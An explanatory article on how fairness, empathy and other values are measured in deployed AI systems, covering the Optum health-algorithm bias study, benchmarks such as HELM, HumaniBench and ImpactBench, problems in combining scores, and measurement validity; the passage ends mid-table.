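# Measuring human values such as fairness and empathy in deployed AI systems

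## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen patients, sort job applications, tutor pupils and talk with people in distress. Developers usually report these systems' performance as accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference answer. People also want the systems to treat them equally, respond humanely when they are frightened, and offer ideas they had not already had. Evaluators call these qualities values and have found them much harder to measure than accuracy.

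Three values come up most often. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups, and researchers have proposed several competing formal measures of it. Empathy, in a system's replies, is wording that shows understanding of and concern for a person's feelings, whatever the writer feels. Creativity is producing things that are new and of some use for the purpose at hand. Researchers dispute all three definitions, but they are enough to start with.

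### How accuracy works

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients have a disease. The software can be right in two ways. It flags a patient who is ill (a true positive) or clears a patient who is healthy (a true negative). It can also be wrong in two ways: a false positive is a healthy patient whom it flags, and a false negative is an ill patient whom it clears. Accuracy is then

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all cases

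Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives the same weight. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, a cautious tool might flag all 100 along with 50 healthy people. A lax tool might flag no healthy people but miss 50 of the ill. Both tools are 95% accurate, but the cautious tool's errors lead to unnecessary follow-ups for 50 healthy people, while the lax tool's errors send 50 ill people home.

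Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome. If only 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses all 10. Engineers have long addressed this by reporting precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill) and recall (the share of ill patients whom the tool flags) alongside accuracy or instead of it.

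For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, more than reported any other family of measures. Only 26 included error bars. Many of the other measures shared a weakness with accuracy, in that they stayed the same if the numbers of false positives and false negatives were swapped. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that in image labelling, labelling a person as an animal lowers the score no more than a harmless mistake does.

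### Models and deployed systems

Most published scores are for a model, the trained mathematical object that turns an input into an output. But people encounter a deployed system, which is a model in real use together with its interface, settings, users and organisation. The same language model can be used in a homework helper and a counselling service, with different hidden instructions, different filters and very different users.

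European law makes a similar distinction between models and systems. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*) describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems once a developer adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually counts as a system because it has some form of interface. The distinction matters because regulators want to give model providers and system providers different duties, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes. Evaluators who study real use define the system more broadly than the recital's example suggests, and include the users and the organisation in what they evaluate.

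Developers mostly compare models by benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as several thousand exam questions with an answer key. Benchmarks are useful because anyone can rerun them and get a comparable number. But a benchmark usually tests the model rather than the deployed system, and its score is usually some form of accuracy. This leaves out four things that matter when measuring values.

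### Averages hide groups

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 come from group A and 100 from group B. The system judges 882 of the A cases and 68 of the B cases correctly.

| | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Group B | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the two group figures, weighted by size: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. Group B accounts for a tenth of the cases but 64% of the errors. A member of group B is 16 times as likely as a member of group A to get a wrong answer, but a buyer who sees only the 95% figure would have no reason to suspect this. A rise in the average also doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. Correcting all 18 errors in group A raises overall accuracy to 96.8%, and so does correcting 18 of the 32 errors in group B, but only the second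 change narrows the gap.

The remedy is to report accuracy by group, which Hutchinson and colleagues found to be rare. Their sample contained no fairness analyses, although every paper in it was from 2017 or later, when fairness was already a mainstream concern in the field. They trace the omission to a habit of discarding the input after the model makes its prediction. An evaluator who keeps only the prediction and the right answer can no longer check who the person was, or whether a pedestrian the vision system missed was on the pavement or crossing the road.

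Reporting by group requires data on group membership, which an evaluator may not have or may not be justified in collecting. It also requires enough cases in each group. With 100 cases, the 68% figure for group B has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is small compared with a gap of 30 points. For a subgroup of 20, the margin grows to about 20 points, and it becomes hard to tell a real disparity from chance.

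### The predicted quantity may be the wrong one

Breaking accuracy down by group would reveal the failure in the table, but it would not have revealed the best-known case of unfairness in a deployed medical algorithm, where the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* put the reach of one such algorithm at about 100 million. Outsiders can seldom examine these products, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues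 (2019) obtained that algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health records, from a large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

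Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against patients' costs and health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. The algorithm looked unbiased when judged by cost, but not when judged by health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

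Both results were true because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending in the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. Sicker people cost more on average, but the system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper points to barriers such as transport, work and child care, to discrimination, and to a well-documented distrust of the health system. Lack of insurance was not the reason, since all the patients were insured. Because of this gap, an algorithm that predicted spending correctly had to rank Black patients as less needy than they were, and predicting spending more accurately would not have helped them.

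To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated swapping White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Press reports emphasized the 46.5% figure, but it needs some care because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that no software has in advance.

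In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share rose to 21.0% for avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% for active chronic conditions, nearly double the share for total cost. The loss in predictive performance was modest. The highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost predictor and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions predictor.

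Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) named the developer as Optum, part of the UnitedHealth Group. Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

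In public, Optum was less accommodating. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes a statement in which the company welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the conclusions misleading. It said the score was only one of many things that health systems should consider, the most important being the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. A spokesperson later went further in an article in Massive Science, blaming one health system's "incorrect use" of the tool and saying Optum had never meant it to guide decisions about care.

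The data do not support the defence that doctors would correct the score, since doctors at this hospital corrected very little of its bias. Among patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have produced 26.9%. As for incorrect use, Obermeyer and colleagues note that an actuarial review of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so if this was misuse, it was industry-wide. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist, made a fairer point in the algorithm's favour when he told Nature that audits should always compare software with the human decisions it replaces. In his team's unpublished comparisons, the software was biased, but less so than the people.

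In this case, cost was a proxy for need. A proxy is an observable quantity that evaluators or developers use in place of something they cannot observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social scientists' term for the unobservable thing, a construct. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is a common proxy that works tolerably but fails for someone like an artist with a fortune and almost no earnings. Operationalization is the step from the construct to a procedure that yields numbers. Here, the assumption linking cost to need failed more for one group than for the other. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. Every accuracy check uses the proxy as its answer key, so only someone with a separate measure of health could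 have found the error.

### Open-ended replies often have no single right answer

Much of what people now ask of language models has no single correct answer, unlike a person's level of need, which has something like a correct value even if nobody recorded it. For example, someone might write that their father died last week and ask how to tell the children. A good reply might offer wording, ask how old the children are, or begin with the writer's own grief. No answer key could list every acceptable reply, and two experienced counsellors might rank the same replies differently.

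Accuracy presupposes that competent readers agree about what would count as good. Hutchinson and colleagues describe this as the assumption that a true answer is "objectively singular and knowable", and observe that it sidelines the cultural side of reading a text or a picture. Measuring accuracy becomes difficult when readers disagree. Length and freedom of form don't cause this difficulty, since a computer can check a long mathematical proof or run a program against tests, however unusual its style.

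Older scoring methods counted the words and phrases that a reply shared with a reference text, which penalizes good replies that use different words. Evaluators now rely more on graders. Human raters can score each reply against written criteria, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge instead, which is a language model that scores an AI system's outputs. It receives the question, the reply and the criteria, and returns a score or picks the better of two replies. This makes it affordable to grade large numbers of replies. The model's score is still a proxy for the opinion of people who never read the reply. Evaluators usually check it by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, so the quality of the check depends on which raters they choose.

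### The setting drops out of the score

The hospital's algorithm gave each patient a number that was used to decide whom to enroll. How that number affected a patient depended on the two cutoffs, the places available and how doctors responded to a referral. The model's accuracy score reflects none of these factors. Another hospital could have used the same software with different cutoffs and enrolled different people.

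Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between evaluating whether a learning method works and evaluating what will happen when people use the model. Most research papers do the first. In their sample, 175 of 195 tested a model on data from the same source as its training data, which is a sensible way to find out whether it has learned anything. A hospital or a school also needs to know, for example, whether staff will follow the output and whether its own population resembles the test set. The system may also change the behaviour it measures, so that last year's test data no longer describe this year's users.

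Researchers who insist on these questions call their approach socio-technical. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces the term to a project in the coal industry that the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for the study of human relations at work, began in 1949. Britain had mechanised its mines, but output was not keeping pace, and absenteeism among the miners averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam where the men worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Elsewhere, mechanised mining had split the work into single tasks under close supervision. On this seam, absenteeism was low, accidents were few and productivity was high.

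Better roof control on the new seam had also made a different way of cutting coal possible, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. But the men had not gone back to hand tools. Trist concluded that results depended on how well the machinery and the work organisation fit each other. On this view, engineers who designed the equipment first and left the people for later were designing only half the system. A socio-technical evaluation of AI applies the same idea by examining the AI system together with the people, organisations and setting in which it works.

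Researchers draw four conclusions from these gaps. Some want more and better standard tests, because even a rough score, if it is shared and repeatable, lets outsiders compare systems and hold developers to account. Others reply that a score for fairness or empathy means little until its makers have said which meaning of the word they are using and shown that the test measures it. A third group would measure systems in clinics, classrooms and offices rather than in the laboratory, because that is where the consequences occur. The most sceptical argue that some values are not properties of the output at all, so whether a reply is empathic, for instance, may depend on who or what produced it and why.

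## The case for scoring values with standard tests

People who build benchmarks for fairness or empathy mostly accept that their scores are crude. But a shared test lets outsiders compare models, shows what a model gains on one value and loses on another, and gives developers something definite to improve. As Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) write in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, "Benchmarks orient AI." On this view, a leaderboard that covers only accuracy is not neutral about values, because a developer can climb it while ignoring them.

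The test results developers publish today partly support the case for standard tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, such as exam questions and programming tasks, but few do so for tests of fairness or safety. According to AI News, only one model in the report's table, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and most had none on fairness. A hospital or school choosing between two models therefore has little information for comparing them except on capability.

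### HELM and the seven measures

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) was an early attempt to compare models on standard tests. Before it, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and some well-known models had no test in common. Even when two developers used the same test, they often worded the prompts differently, which could move a model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised the average coverage to 96%.

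They also measured seven qualities on 16 core tasks, wherever they could: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Earlier test suites had often used a separate dataset for a quality such as toxicity. Measuring all seven on the same tasks shows the trade-offs between them. For example, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers introduced disturbances such as typing errors.

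HELM's fairness score works in a similar way. The researchers alter the input, for instance by changing its dialect, and record accuracy on the worst version. Across models, this score rose and fell closely with ordinary accuracy, partly because it is itself an accuracy score. More informative gaps appeared where the researchers knew which group a text came from. Meta's OPT predicted a collection of tweets better than any other model, but it needed about 40% more bits per byte to encode African American English than White English (2.114 versus 1.506). Liang and colleagues call fairness a contested concept that evaluators can measure in many ways, and they offer HELM's version as one of them.

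### HumaniBench: from news photographs to scores

HELM tested text-only models and had no score for empathy. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), from the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Central Florida, tests multimodal models, which answer questions about images as well as text. It scores them on seven principles: fairness, ethics, understanding, reasoning, language inclusivity, empathy and robustness.

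The researchers collected the lead photographs of news stories published between April and September 2024 and kept about 1,500 after removing near-duplicates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted captions, questions and tags for the age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and sport of the people shown. Ten experts in computer science, ethics, social science and psychology then corrected or rejected the drafts, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The experts' final version serves as the gold label, against which answers are scored. The researchers reused each photograph with several question types, languages and distortions, producing about 32,000 items.

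| Task | What the model does | Items | Principles scored besides fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | Answers open questions about a scene | 13,600 | Ethics, understanding, reasoning |
| Instance identity | Answers questions about one person or object | 1,400 | Ethics, understanding, reasoning |
| Multiple choice | Picks one of four answers | 1,800 | Ethics, understanding, reasoning |
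| Multilinguality | Answers in 11 languages | 13,800 | Language inclusivity |
| Visual grounding | Locates a described person or thing with a box | 285 | Understanding |
| Empathetic captioning | Describes a sensitive scene with compassion | 204 | Empathy |
| Image resilience | Answers again after blur, noise or compression | 1,500 | Robustness |

A program scores accuracy and box positions against the gold labels. A model judge scores qualities of the wording, including bias, harmful content, coherence and empathy. Raza and colleagues calibrated the judge on examples that experts had marked, but they do not report how often it agreed with people. A full run takes about three hours of GPU time per model, so almost any laboratory could repeat it.

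For empathy, the model receives a photograph and an instruction to describe it in a warm, compassionate style. The judge scores the caption from 0 to 100 using a rubric for emotion, tone and perspective. Raza and colleagues say the rubric covers recognition of the user's emotion, but the only emotions in the task are those of the people in the photograph. A high score is good evidence that a model can write warmly on request, but much weaker evidence of how it would answer someone who writes that their father died last week and doesn't ask for warmth.

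Raza and colleagues define fairness as accuracy broken down by social attribute, with attention to the gaps. But the ranking formula averages a model's accuracy across the five attributes within each task, then averages the seven tasks. This obscures gaps just as overall accuracy does. A model with 80% accuracy for one group and 40% for another gets the same score as a model with 60% for both.

The published breakdown is also by attribute rather than by group. It usefully shows that models do worse on items about race than on items about age, but not whether they do worse on photographs of Black people than on photographs of White people, which is closer to what most people mean by unfairness.

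### Why the fairest model had a high bias score

Raza and colleagues tested 15 models, 13 open (anyone can download them) and two proprietary. No model led on every principle. These are the scores out of 100 for five of the models, with each model's rank among the 15.

| Model | Fairness | Ethics | Empathy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 61.1 (2nd) | 99.0 (1st) | 90.5 (1st) | 50.9 (9th) |
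| Gemini 2.0 Flash (proprietary) | 61.0 (3rd) | 98.9 (2nd) | 89.5 (2nd) | 57.2 (3rd) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (open) | 63.1 (1st) | 96.5 (5th) | 73.8 (7th) | 53.6 (7th) |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (open) | 59.7 (4th) | 94.4 (12th) | 66.3 (13th) | 60.6 (1st) |
| DeepSeek VL2-small (open) | 48.8 (15th) | 90.6 (15th) | 59.3 (14th) | 55.7 (6th) |

GPT-4o wrote the most empathic captions, but distorting the images cut its accuracy from 65.9% to 40.8%. It also did worse in Tamil (58.1%) than in English (64.6%). A developer can act on findings like these and rerun the test to see whether a change has helped. When asked to reason step by step, for instance, nearly all the models gained two to four points of accuracy on scene understanding.

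The fairness column is harder to accept. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B came first, yet the judge gave its answers on scene understanding an average bias score of 9.33%, against 0.90% for GPT-4o. The judge's rubric treats an answer scoring below 10 as essentially neutral, so the average doesn't mean that most of Qwen's answers were prejudiced, though a minority could have been. Three features of the scoring make it possible for Qwen to rank first in fairness despite its higher bias score.

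Bias counts towards the ethics score and has no effect on the fairness score, so a model can describe people in stereotypes and still rank first on fairness if it answers enough questions correctly.

All seven tasks also count equally towards fairness, whatever their size or subject. The task of locating people and objects with boxes has 285 items but carries as much weight as the 13,600 items on scene understanding. GPT-4o was more accurate than Qwen on every attribute in the first three tasks, and in all 11 languages, so Qwen's lead must have come from the remaining tasks. It was far ahead on two of them. On the box-drawing task, Qwen scored 98.4% and GPT-4o scored 63.5%, giving no box at all for 73% of the images. On the undistorted images in the resilience task, Qwen was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 65.9%. Qwen's first place for fairness therefore depends a good deal on how well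 it finds things in pictures.

The scoring of "Uncertain" answers also matters. One item asks which ethnic background an athlete might represent, judging by his appearance and outfit. A model that answers "Uncertain" gets no accuracy credit and no bias penalty. Raza and colleagues chose this rule so that cautious refusals would not count as biased behaviour, which is sensible for the ethics score. But on the fairness score, a model loses points for declining to guess someone's ethnicity from a photograph, even though many people would consider declining fairer.

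Ranking the models by gaps would not settle the matter either. GPT-4o had a smaller gap than Qwen between its best and worst attributes on scene understanding (6.4 points against 7.0) and instance identity (2.3 against 6.6), but Qwen had the smaller gap on multiple choice (4.2 against 8.5). Raza and colleagues describe open models as strong on fairness in one passage and as having larger fairness gaps in another. An earlier abstract, *Human-Centric Framework for Large Multimodal Models Evaluation*, reported that proprietary models were generally ahead on fairness.

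The published scores also seem inconsistent with the stated method. Raza and colleagues say they rescaled each score so that the best model on a task gets 100% and the worst gets zero. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy in every language, so it should have scored 100 for language inclusivity, but its published score is 62.5. The published figures look more like plain averages. The top four models are also within 3.4 points of each other on fairness, so their order is not very reliable.

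The larger limitation, which Raza and colleagues acknowledge, is that their proxies capture behavioural signals associated with each principle rather than the whole principle. They also write that race labels, which annotators judged by eye, need to be treated with care, and that there is a risk of circularity because GPT-4o drafted items for a test on which it was later ranked. In *When AI Meets Human Matters*, Raza and Chatrath (2025) call HumaniBench a diagnostic tool and "more than a scorecard". The Qwen result supports that use. Readers can learn what each model does well from the results for individual tasks, but they will probably be misled if they read only the word "fairness" above a column of ranks.

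### Suites with newer models

HumaniBench's results are now of little use for choosing a model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, and the online leaderboard still listed the same 15 models in April 2026. Suites published in 2026 cover newer models, but each measures a different quantity under the name "fairness".

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test suite for mental-health uses, scores fairness by the range and standard deviation of a model's results across groups. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had relatively small spreads in most categories. This measure shows gaps between groups that HumaniBench's average hides, but it gives a perfect score to a model that serves every group equally badly.

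Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) score fairness in *aiXamine* as the average of four tests. One checks for stereotypes in ambiguous situations, and another whether a model's predictions of income or occupation vary with a person's gender, race or age. The other two check for needlessly gendered wording and for a preference for particular ideologies. They ran 121 models through 46 tests and grouped the results into nine scores. GPT-5 had the best overall average, at 81.8, but scored only 68.8 for fairness and bias. Google's open model Gemma4-31B had the highest fairness score, at 79.0.

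The broadest of the new suites is ImpactBench, from the MIT Media Lab and several universities. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue that single questions miss behaviour that emerges only over a conversation. Their suite has 809 metrics, each covering one observable behaviour labelled as good or bad for the user. For each metric, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in six scenarios and presses the tested model over six turns. A model judge then decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models produces 48,540 conversations.

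In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. On the desirable behaviours, they did well for creativity (80.5%) and for mental and emotional health (79.1%), but badly for learning (45.9%). One model first asked a student for ideas but ended up supplying the whole essay. In emotional conversations, models often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but they avoided pet names and endearments in only 13.3% of the relevant tests. An affectionate tone that might earn points for empathy in HumaniBench can count as a harm in ImpactBench, because the researchers worry that users will become dependent on the model.

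These percentages come from stress tests, so they don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also cautions that the percentages describe model configurations rather than complete products, and that passing a test of whether a model supports users' autonomy doesn't prove that users become more autonomous.

### Combining several values into one ranking

Buyers and journalists usually want to know which model is best overall. Answering that requires a rule for combining the scores, and different rules can rank different models first.

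HumaniBench (Raza et al.), for example, orders models by their average rank over seven principles and lists GPT-4o first, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash actually tie, since each model's ranks add up to 19. The Vector Institute's online leaderboard averages the scores instead, which puts Gemini ahead by 74.4 to 74.0. The tie also depends on which other models were included. Llama 3.2-11B, 13th overall, beats GPT-4o only on robustness and doesn't beat Gemini on any principle. Without it, GPT-4o would have moved up to eighth on robustness and taken the lead outright, even though both leading models' scores would have stayed the same.

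*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a voting problem in which the measures are the voters and the models are the candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. The difficulty appears in real benchmark data, such as HELM's results below for three models on formal logic exam questions, where lower is better for time and length.

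| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

On the three measures of accuracy, time and length, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote across the measures therefore produces a cycle in which each model loses to another, so none is best. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 exam subjects. Averaging ranks avoids cycles but makes the ranking fragile again, as in the HumaniBench tie. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they could reverse the order of two models by adding another.

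They also identify conditions under which a majority vote gives a coherent ranking. One is that the models can be ordered, say from small and fast to large and accurate, so that every measure peaks at one point and declines on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. Their examples of cycles involve accuracy and efficiency, so the examples do not establish how often fairness and empathy would conflict in the same way.

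Even with a coherent rule, someone has to decide how much each value matters. Deniz and colleagues reweighted their nine scores for six kinds of user, such as a healthcare provider and a company that wants a coding assistant. Among the top 15 models, the winner changed in four of the six cases, and 27% of the pairwise orderings reversed between one set of priorities and another. GPT-4o moved by 13 places. Broad tiers stayed fairly stable across 10,000 random sets of weights, so an overall score can separate strong models from weak ones, but choosing among the strong ones requires a decision about priorities.

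ImpactBench names no single best model and has no official weighting, so readers decide how to weigh the scores. It reports desirable and harmful behaviours separately because a model can be helpful and still do harm. A parent can look up emotional dependence in conversations with teenagers, a teacher can look up learning, and both can read the transcripts behind the score.

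## The case for defining a value before scoring it

Weighing fairness against empathy makes sense only if the fairness score measures fairness. HumaniBench, TrustMH-Bench and aiXamine each use the word "fairness" differently. Some researchers attribute this to test makers choosing what to count before they have settled what they are trying to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach made this argument about fairness in 2021. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended it to generative AI in *Position*. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts such as ideology, democracy and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues argue that the qualities people want to measure in AI systems are of the same kind. They recommend that evaluators learn from social scientists' methods rather than use existing tests, which psychologists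 and others designed for people.

### True value plus error

Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, because hardly anyone argues about what it is. Even here the measurer has to make decisions, such as whether shoes count, or whether sitting height matters more for someone who uses a wheelchair. After that, each reading has two parts:

measured height = true height + error

Holding the tape at an angle makes a height reading slightly too large, and misreading a mark may make it slightly too small. If these errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. If each reading is typically off by 1 cm, the mean of 100 independent readings will typically be off by 0.1 cm.

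Heights on dating websites don't behave like this. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height, but that men do so more often and by more. The error now includes a part that depends on the group:

measured height = true height + the group's average overstatement + random error

Suppose men add 2 cm to their height on average and women add 1 cm. Averaging over a million profiles removes the random error but not these overstatements, so the measured gap between men and women is 1 cm too large, and collecting more data won't correct it.

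The hospital algorithm's cost proxy had the same fault. Fairness audits are especially vulnerable to it because they measure differences between groups. If a grader marks replies in one dialect five points too low, the audit will show a five-point gap where there is none, or hide a real gap in that dialect's favor.

### The teacher who scored 6 and then 96

Many US school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, in a case Jacobs and Wallach retell from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

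Test-retest reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the thing measured has not changed. Clifford is very unlikely to have gone from terrible to excellent in a year, so most of the 90-point jump probably came from the model. But different results don't always mean a measurement is unreliable, because the thing measured sometimes changes. Adults get shorter as they age, for instance, and a tape measure that shows this is working correctly.

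Reliability, which includes agreement between raters, is also not enough. Someone who reports the same inflated height every time is consistent but wrong. A score is valid if it reflects the right thing, and checking that requires a statement of what the right thing is.

### Four levels, from a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues take their four-level procedure from *Measurement Validity* (2002), where the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier aimed to separate measurement problems from disputes about concepts. Wallach and colleagues illustrate the levels with text that demeans social groups, which a developer might want to count in a chatbot's outputs.

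| Level | What it is | For demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Every way of demeaning any social group |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things an observer can find | A list of linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups, with a rule for adding them up |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces scores | Annotators, written guidelines and a way of combining their counts |
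| Measurements | The scores themselves | The number of matching passages in each output |

Getting from the first level to the second is the hard part. An evaluator might choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then adopt a published definition of demeaning text as text that has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two people applying this definition could still disagree, because they have to decide for themselves what is offensive.

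In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define demeaning text as text that disempowers a group by marking it off as different from others. They draw on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that studies what people do by saying things, such as promising or threatening. They list 20 patterns in four families: stigmatizing a group, treating it as an outsider, reducing it to one trait, and dehumanizing it. Calling a group "such babies", asking why its members are always whining, and saying that they need discipline all count as dehumanizing because each treats adults as children. Praise can also be demeaning, as when a remark about how brave a group is in the face of adversity reduces its members to a single flattering trait.

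They distinguish demeaning text from stereotyping, which treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member of the group, and from erasure, such as denying that bisexuality exists. An evaluator who counted all three together would get a higher count from the same outputs than one who counted only demeaning text, and both counts could be correct.

At the third level, the evaluator decides who will look for the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at recognising them, members of the groups know things about such remarks that outsiders don't, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training. All of them need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to expose ambiguities. A trained classifier could also do the counting.

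The measurements are then simple sums. An output that compares disabled people to children and urges readers to avoid them scores 2. If 1,000 outputs contain 30 matches, the total is 30, whether the matches are spread over 30 outputs or all occur in one. A mild insult also counts as much as a threat. Many people would object to that, and they could do so without reading any code, because the rule is part of the written definition. Wallach and colleagues regard this as a main benefit of the second level, since users, policymakers and members of the groups concerned can debate a definition, while few of them could critique a classifier.

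The evaluator must also say which outputs the score covers. Outputs from typical use show what an ordinary user is likely to see, while outputs from people trying to provoke the system are more useful for building safeguards. An unreleased system has no typical use to sample. Replaying conversations from an older product doesn't solve the problem, because users' messages depend on the replies they have just received. Developers therefore often simulate users, as ImpactBench does, and then have to show that the simulated users resemble real ones.

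### Do evaluators really skip the definition?

Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both give a general definition of a stereotype, but the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide the details themselves. They may have disagreed, for example, about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

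A larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), gives partial support. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about three in five benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

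*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses these findings to argue that many benchmarks are "largely useless". This is a stronger claim than the review makes. A test may be good even if its maker publishes no evidence of validity, although a buyer has no way of knowing whether it is.

People who evaluate AI systems professionally seem to care about the missing definitions. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them, mostly at technology companies, about public tests for stereotyping, demeaning text and similar harms. All 12 had rejected at least one test as unsuitable, and seven complained of concepts that the tests' makers had not clearly defined or connected to any theory. One found that many samples in a dataset meant for studying gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained gendered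 words. We can't tell from the interviews how common such complaints are. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 cold emails, and they think their sample probably leans towards people who had run into trouble.

### Seven kinds of validity

Once a definition exists, an evaluator can check the scores against it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven types of validity, each providing a different kind of evidence. The examples below again concern demeaning text and mostly follow Wallach and colleagues.

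| Kind | Question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look plausible? | A colleague notices that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. |
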